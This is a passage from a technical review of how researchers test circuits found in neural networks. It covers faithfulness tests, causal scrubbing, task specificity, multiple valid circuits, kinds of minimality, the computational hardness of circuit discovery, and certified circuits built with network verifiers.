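The Tracr circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. The four other circuits failed the equivalence test, outscoring the full model on only 3% of inputs (induction), 7% (years), 10% (docstring) and 24% (names). This test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. The invented circuit above would pass because it has the larger gap on three sentences out of five. Given enough inputs, a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail.

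To test independence, Shi and colleagues pair the full model's score on each input with its score without the circuit, and measure how closely the two are related. They then shuffle the pairings many times. If the shuffled pairs are rarely as closely related as the real ones, the rest of the model must still contain information about the task, and the circuit fails. Only the induction circuit passed. But it's easier to pass when there is little data, and the induction dataset has just 40 sequences, although each is 300 tokens long. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this test or the equivalence test misses a real difference.

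To get examples of unnecessary edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, then check whether each of the circuit's own edges has a larger effect than 90% of these random ones. The names and years circuits failed. About 20% of the edges in the names circuit and about 50% in the years circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The paper's results for the docstring circuit are inconsistent. It passes in the main results but not in the appendix, where fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from the random ones.

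The sufficiency test compares the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The names and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. This rules out luck, but the 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random 90% of the edges will almost always leave out something essential.

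In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could include parts of the real one. Strangely, on the names and years tasks, replacing everything in the model with counterfactual values did less damage than replacing only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. Their result also supports Miller and colleagues' warning about replacement values.

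### Causal scrubbing

These tests can show that a set of parts matters, but not what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test claims about both. The method replaces every value in the network that, according to the proposed explanation, could change without affecting the behaviour.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a second computational graph, simpler than the network's, and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each of its nodes. For example, suppose a network reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D combines them to check whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. One round of the test has five steps:

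1. Choose an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). Under the hypothesis, D's result is "true".
2. Choose another input for which D's result should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4). Here A's result should be "true" and B's "false".
3. Choose separate inputs that should give A and B those results. For A, the first number could be 4, and for B, the second number could be 2.
4. Use random inputs for everything supposedly irrelevant, including C, the other two numbers that A receives and the other two that B receives.
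5. Compute D from these values and measure the loss against the original label.

None of the original numbers remain, but D should still get a "true" from A and a "false" from B, so its result should still be "true". The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the unaltered network's. If A also depended on the third number, for example, the random values in step 4 would disrupt it and the loss would probably rise.

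Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In one hypothesis, three attention heads provide the important information. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening one. Researchers can start with a broad hypothesis like this and make it more specific, checking after each change whether the loss stays low.

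Researchers have to make the hypothesis specific themselves, because a vague one passes easily. If the hypothesis is that the entire network is one important part, there is nothing to scrub. A hypothesis can also pass if it is too detailed. Suppose part A stores only whether the first number is greater than 3, but the hypothesis is that it stores the exact number. The test then swaps A's value only between inputs with the same first number, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. The test also checks only which inputs are interchangeable, not how a part represents its result, so A could use a high value for either "true" or "false".

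Errors can also offset each other, as with the earlier pair of parts that added +5 and −5 to a score. A hypothesis that wrongly treats two such parts as irrelevant still passes if scrubbing them leaves the average loss unchanged. Researchers could compare the whole distribution of losses instead, but the method's developers prefer the average. They argue that some of a model's behaviour may be noise, which a hypothesis shouldn't have to explain.

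Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method, that passing the test doesn't guarantee a desirable hypothesis. Redwood Research replies more broadly that, unlike a mathematical proof, support for an interpretation may be overturned by later arguments.

A failed test isn't conclusive either, because causal scrubbing combines values from many inputs, and the replacement values themselves may cause some of the damage, as Li and Janson found with resampling. Redwood Research defends resampling by arguing that it matches the claim under test, that a part's value carries no relevant information about this particular input. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether the network can work without the part's usual variation.

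The method can also take a lot of computation. Each path through the network may need its own input, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. They left this kind of test out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

### One task or many

A whole circuit may be necessary for its task only because it is necessary for nearly every task, as GPT-2 small's first MLP block is. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks: the names task, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they ablated its circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy. They subtracted the average drop that ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits caused on the same task. A difference near zero means the circuit isn't specific to its task.

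| Units in the circuit | Difference with EAP-IG scores | Difference with RelP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were built from heads and MLP blocks scored with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage to a task as ablating its own, because the circuits overlap, especially in their MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's heads and blocks. The other three were heads, one of which attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

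The parts unique to one task's circuit clearly did task-specific work only for addition. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the unique parts reduced performance on other tasks nearly as much as on the task itself, or more.

Neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one example of a task to the next. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Circuits made of large units were consistent but not specific, so no unit size gave both. The names task was an exception even among neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit didn't reduce the model's accuracy on it at all.

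Low specificity may result from how the models work rather than from a flaw in the methods. Li and Subramani suggest that training could favour general-purpose mechanisms that many tasks share, and that this might help models generalise. In that case, a circuit of heads and blocks could correctly identify what the model uses for a task, but researchers couldn't treat it as an explanation of that task in particular.

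Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, attribute some of the unrelated parts to the text used in the search. Natural text rarely requires only one skill. For example, if some samples of repeated sequences also involve arithmetic, a search that preserves the model's output has to keep the parts that do the arithmetic.

To address this, Chen and colleagues compare circuits for three versions of each text. One original text is "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 small continues with "question", partly because that word followed "a" earlier. The second version changes the text to remove the target skill but keep other influences. The third isolates what the model predicts from the last token alone. They keep a path through the network if it often appears in the original text's circuit but in neither of the other two.

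Chen and colleagues collected over 10,000 samples for three skills: using the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence, and following the pattern of worked examples. This gave between 325 and 622 paths for each set of samples. When they removed these paths, the model almost never produced its original token, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This seems to have happened whichever skill's paths they removed, so the result is stronger evidence that the paths matter than that each set serves only one skill. They argue that the complex skills build on the simpler ones, which would explain some of the overlap.

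They also concede that the paths for a skill can't reproduce the model's output, because the output depends on the other influences too. The usual faithfulness tests therefore don't apply. There is a further difficulty in separating paths that meet in the same MLP block, because the block's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. If a block squared its input, then

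$$(a + b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$$

and the last term would belong to neither path. Chen and colleagues put such terms into separate compensation components. These make the sum exact, but they aren't part of any skill's path, so an effect that depends on two paths interacting doesn't get credited to either.

### How much a circuit has to explain

A circuit that leaves out much of the behaviour can still be useful for some purposes. For example, Miller and colleagues note that the athlete circuit's 0% score doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to find everything that produces the answer.

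In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully. They proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and testing on measurable tasks whether a method helps. By that standard, a partial explanation is good enough if it improves results on the task. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Gao defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work and cited the circuits from weight-sparse models as progress towards it.

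Which tests matter depends on the goal. Someone who wants to remove one ability from a model can accept an incomplete circuit, but not one whose removal harms every other task just as much. Someone who claims to understand how the model performs a task needs a circuit that matches the model on individual inputs, including those the model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, which is useful by either standard because it improves understanding of the model and reveals a practical weakness.

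## Whether the isolated part is unique, smallest or provably sufficient

A circuit that passes a strict test may be one of many that would pass. It may also contain parts it doesn't need, and it may fail on inputs just outside the test sample. The claims that a circuit is unique for a task, minimal and faithful therefore each need separate evidence.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the concept of identifiability from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if data can determine a single value for each of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers apply. To test whether explanations are identifiable, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

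One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tested all its subgraphs and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly in isolation. For a single circuit, they also found more than one set of logic gates that matched the neurons' values exactly.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR:

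- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then require either condition.

Both algorithms fitted perfectly. In total, 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

The count of 85 may overstate the disagreement, because some of those circuits could be others with harmless neurons added. The two algorithms are stronger evidence of disagreement, since they have different intermediate steps and passed the test meant to show how a network uses its parts. But results from a network with six hidden neurons may not hold for a language model.

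### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using a word-copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct next word was the target.

The task is the same for any words, so Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, drawing new words each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

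The table compares the circuits. Overlap is again shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
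| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap more in their edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But the difference is only 0.013 to 0.032, which is comparable to the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and the circuits worked almost as well on words from other bands as on words from their own. Comparing only the edges could therefore make the models seem to handle rare and common words differently. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edges and performance phantom specialization.

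They also looked at which edges recur. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest (70 million weights), which was too poor at the task for a stable estimate. The model may have several routes for the same information, with ACDC keeping different ones each time. An edge on one of these routes would then be missing from some circuits, so requiring it in all of them would be too strict. Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the edges found in most of them.

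Makou and colleagues also swapped activations in the complete models, copying the residual stream at the last token from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the source run's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did hardly any better.

But the circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others, but the extra edges apparently still help with rare words. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, didn't show the same pattern. The circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits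 found with common words did better on rarer words than circuits found with rarer words did on common ones.

### A task with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference in function means little if the tests couldn't have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

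Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the memorised answers. These ablations confirmed, without a circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components.

The circuit search then gave a very different result from the one for word frequency. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, where their sizes alone would produce 0.141. A circuit was right 99.9% of the time on its own rule and 58% of the time on the other rule, which is little better than guessing between the two rules' answers.

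The method can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between attention heads and MLP blocks, but it could miss subtler ones. Makou and colleagues estimate that their test on the copying task could easily miss an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, depending on the model. They also kept or dropped each edge at all tokens together, so the test could not distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edges at different tokens.

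### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

These results depend on testing exactly the edges that the search selected. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 200 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal value on that edge and puts counterfactual values on the other 199. Source-level evaluation keeps the normal value on all 200, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

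The accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions depended heavily on the choice between edge level and source level. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. Makou and colleagues measured the gap only for the common edges. The complete circuits for Pythia-1.4B already had an accuracy of 88% at edge level, so they had much less room for improvement.

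Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete set of edges look almost perfect. It can also hide differences between circuits that have different edges but the same source components. But in Miller and colleagues' tests of the circuit for the Mary and John task, keeping whole heads lowered the score. In both cases, the test covered a larger subgraph than the researchers had described.

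### Whether it matters that there are several

Programmers accept that a program can have several valid slices. In the example from *ORBS*, deletion order determines whether line 3 or line 4 stays. Either slice gives the right value, so a programmer can use whichever one the tool finds.

Méloux and colleagues describe a similar view of networks, in which several explanations can be equally good if they only have to predict a network's behaviour or show how to change it. The copying circuits seem to fit this view. In the standard copying mechanism, some heads attend to the previous token, and others find an earlier match and copy what came next. Depending on the model, 85% to 100% of this mechanism lies in the edges common to all five conditions. The circuits differ mostly in connections that can substitute for one another.

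The XOR network is more troubling. Philosophers of science often defend having several explanations by arguing that they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. That defence doesn't apply here, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification. A researcher who had tested only one of the two algorithms would have found a perfect match and had no reason to suspect that another existed.

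When a task has several valid circuits, researchers can also conclude less about the parts left out of any one of them. A part outside one circuit may be inside another, so its exclusion shows only that the model can do the task without it when the selected parts are present. That is enough if the goal is to find a working subgraph, but it doesn't establish that the part has no role in the task.

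The variation among the 75 copying circuits doesn't show that the model has independent backup circuits, because removing any one of the 75 reduced accuracy to zero or to one correct answer in 225. Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons for the variation: an unstable search, several small subgraphs with the same function, and several independent pathways in the model. Their results support the first two. They haven't tested the third, which would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

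### Four meanings of minimal

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but the word can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish them with a network of six parts that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Writing XOR as $\oplus$, the parts are

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

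and the output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus v_6$. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. All the circuits in the table do the same.

| Parts kept | What can still go | Kind of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| All six | $v_6$ alone, but not $v_1$ alone | Quasi-minimal: at least one part is indispensable |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, but no single part | Locally minimal |
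| $v_2, v_4$ | Nothing | Subset-minimal |
| $v_1$ | Nothing, and no working circuit is smaller | Cardinally minimal |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, $v_1$ to $v_5$, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output.

Most tests of minimality remove one part at a time, so they can establish local minimality at best. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ would pass such a test, even though two of its three parts are unnecessary. The circuit of $v_2$ and $v_4$ passes a stricter test, because no combination of its parts can be removed. But it is still twice as large as necessary, and a search that only deletes parts could never reach $v_1$ from it.

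The search procedure determines which kind of minimality a researcher can claim. Testing each part once doesn't guarantee even local minimality, because a later deletion can make a part that was tested earlier unnecessary. Repeating the tests until no more parts can be removed, as in observation-based slicing, guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts.

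A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a condition called monotonicity. Suppose the search kept part $c$ because the circuit failed without it. If a smaller circuit without $c$ worked, adding the other parts back would produce the set that had just failed, which monotonicity rules out. The six-part network violates monotonicity, since $v_1$ works alone but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together don't. GPT-2 small's negative heads suggest that language models can violate it too.

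### Why the smallest slice is out of reach

Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the shortest slice of a program, however long it runs.

```
1  x := 0
2  (some code that never uses x)
3  x := 1
4  write(x)
```

The criterion is the value of `x` at line 4. If the code in line 2 finishes, `x` is 1 at line 4, and any valid slice must contain line 3. If that code runs forever, the empty program is a valid slice, because a slice has to match the original only on inputs for which the original halts. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore determine whether any given piece of code eventually stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

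That obstacle does not apply to an ordinary neural network, because a pass through it always ends after a fixed number of operations. A researcher with a fixed set of test inputs could find the smallest circuit by trying every subset of parts, but there are far too many to try. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which makes about $9 \times 10^{46}$ subsets, even without counting edges or neurons.

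Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this search. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the parts. One problem they studied is how to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input when every other neuron is ablated.

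They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of the queries they studied, no efficient method is guaranteed to come close to the best answer, or even to be right most of the time.

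Some queries are harder still, such as those about global circuits. A global circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, so even checking a proposed one may be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some of these harder queries into better-understood problems that already have good practical methods.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. If the whole network works and the empty one doesn't, removing parts one by one in any fixed order must break the circuit at some point, and a binary search can find such a point.

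Suppose the parts of the six-part network are removed in the order $v_6, v_5, v_4, v_3, v_2, v_1$. Removing the first three leaves a working circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Removing $v_3$ as well makes the circuit fail. Two tests are therefore enough to find a working circuit and a part it can't lose. For the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, about 15 tests would be enough. But the search guarantees only one indispensable part, and many of the others may be unnecessary.

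These worst-case results show that no efficient method can handle every network, but trained networks may have structure that makes them easier than the hardest examples. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because researchers don't yet know which assumptions about real networks would be safe, and they think experience with unfaithful circuits suggests that the difficulty is real. NP-hardness doesn't show that the circuits researchers have already found are wrong, or that a search can't find a small and useful one. But a researcher who claims to have found the smallest circuit needs evidence from that particular network, because no fast general-purpose search can guarantee finding it.

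In practice, isolating the relevant part is still harder in a network than in a program. A programmer can fall back on the safe slice found by tracing dependences, but the same tracing keeps nearly everything in a transformer.

### Checking a whole region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues address the third claim, that a circuit is sufficient. They use a network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a continuous region violates a given condition, instead of comparing the circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs.

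Suppose the full network computes $2x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the circuit keeps only $2x$. The two agree exactly at $x = 0.9$. We allow their outputs to differ by up to 0.2 and consider every input within 0.2 of 0.9. The largest such input is $x = 1.1$, where the missing term reaches its maximum of 0.1, so the circuit passes. If the region extends to 0.4 on either side, it includes $x = 1.3$, where the missing term is 0.3. The verifier would then reject the circuit, although a test at 0.9 alone would accept it.

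Verifiers calculate bounds like these through every layer. The bounds usually become looser from layer to layer, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately, which takes up most of the running time.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but here the question is about two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network $G$ and the circuit $C$ into one larger network with a shared input. For an image $x$ whose right class is $k$, the verifier has to prove that

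$$|f_G(z)_k - f_C(z)_k| \le \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $f(z)_k$ is the score for class $k$, $\delta$ is the allowed difference and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The search makes one pass backwards through the network and removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still satisfies the condition.

They applied this to four small image networks from verification research. The parts were neurons in the digit classifier and filters in the others. (A filter detects one small pattern anywhere in an image.) They compared the certified circuits with those from an ordinary search, which tested each removal only on the images themselves. Most runs used three images, all from the same class in the classification tasks.

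| Images | Parts in the network | Parts kept, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Parts kept, certified search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

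The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though the altered images look almost identical to the originals. The certified search avoided these failures with at most about three more parts on average, but it took much longer. The comparison somewhat favors the certified search, because the ordinary search didn't test any altered images. Testing a few hundred would have taken far less time than a proof and might have caught many of the failures.

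A certified circuit could still give a different answer from the full network. The certificate allows the right class's score to change by up to 2 logits for digits and objects and 5 for traffic signs, and it doesn't cover the other classes' scores. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the right class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. This condition was apparently easier to meet, since the certified circuits shrank from 15.8 neurons to 12.0 on average, and 73% of the ordinary circuits, which averaged 5.2 neurons, met it throughout the region, compared with 19.2% for the first condition.

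Requiring agreement on more inputs also makes the circuits larger, and static slices are larger than dynamic slices for much the same reason. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change per pixel on the digit images from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. Even at 0.05, the region covered only a small neighbourhood around a few images.

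### Certifying the replacement values and the size

A circuit also has to work whatever values the excluded parts take, so Hadad and colleagues certify it for a continuous range of replacement values. The circuit runs on the original image $x$, while each excluded part receives the value it would have on an altered image $z$. The verifier has to prove that the correct class's score stays within $\delta$ for every $z$ in the allowed region.

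Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition, depending on the task and method. Certified circuits were about the same size or slightly smaller, but for the CIFAR-10 network, with an allowed difference of 0.1, they took an average of 90 minutes to find and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

Certifying inputs and replacement values together can also help show that a circuit is subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotonic under two conditions, and a single pass then finds such a circuit. First, the region for replacement values must include the region for inputs. Second, if some parts take their values from one image in the region and the rest from another, a single image in the region must produce the whole combination. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, if one neuron computes $x$ and another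 computes $-x$, each can be 1 for some input between −1 and 1, but no input makes them both 1.

When the test is monotonic, we can also find the smallest circuit by using blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal from the full network makes the test fail. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit. Suppose a network needs part $a$ and either $b$ or $c$. Its blocking sets include $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, so $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ are both smallest circuits. Even the smallest circuit, then, needn't be unique.

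Finding all the blocking sets is usually impossible, but a partial list still gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. That limit is the size of the smallest set that contains at least one part from every blocking set on the list. If this set also passes the test, it is a smallest circuit. Finding the set is an NP-hard problem, although modern solvers often handle it well.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits, listing blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of verifier runs, which they divided among 14 parallel workers. In some cases, the single-pass circuit matched the lower limit on size, so no smaller circuit was possible. If the test is monotonic, this is much stronger evidence that a circuit is the smallest possible than a failed attempt to remove one more part.

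The largest network had 72 parts, which is far from the scale a language model would require. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect the tools to improve.

Even with the proof about replacement values, a part that looks removable can be essential to the answer. An ablation is supposed to remove information about the current input, but a replacement value from an almost identical image is so close to the part's normal value that it retains nearly all of that information. In one run, the combined test accepted a circuit with no parts, a case that Hadad and colleagues left out of their results. Wider regions make the test more meaningful but also make parts harder to exclude. On the digits, increasing the allowed change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of the circuits certified for replacement values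 from 11.3 neurons to 23.2.
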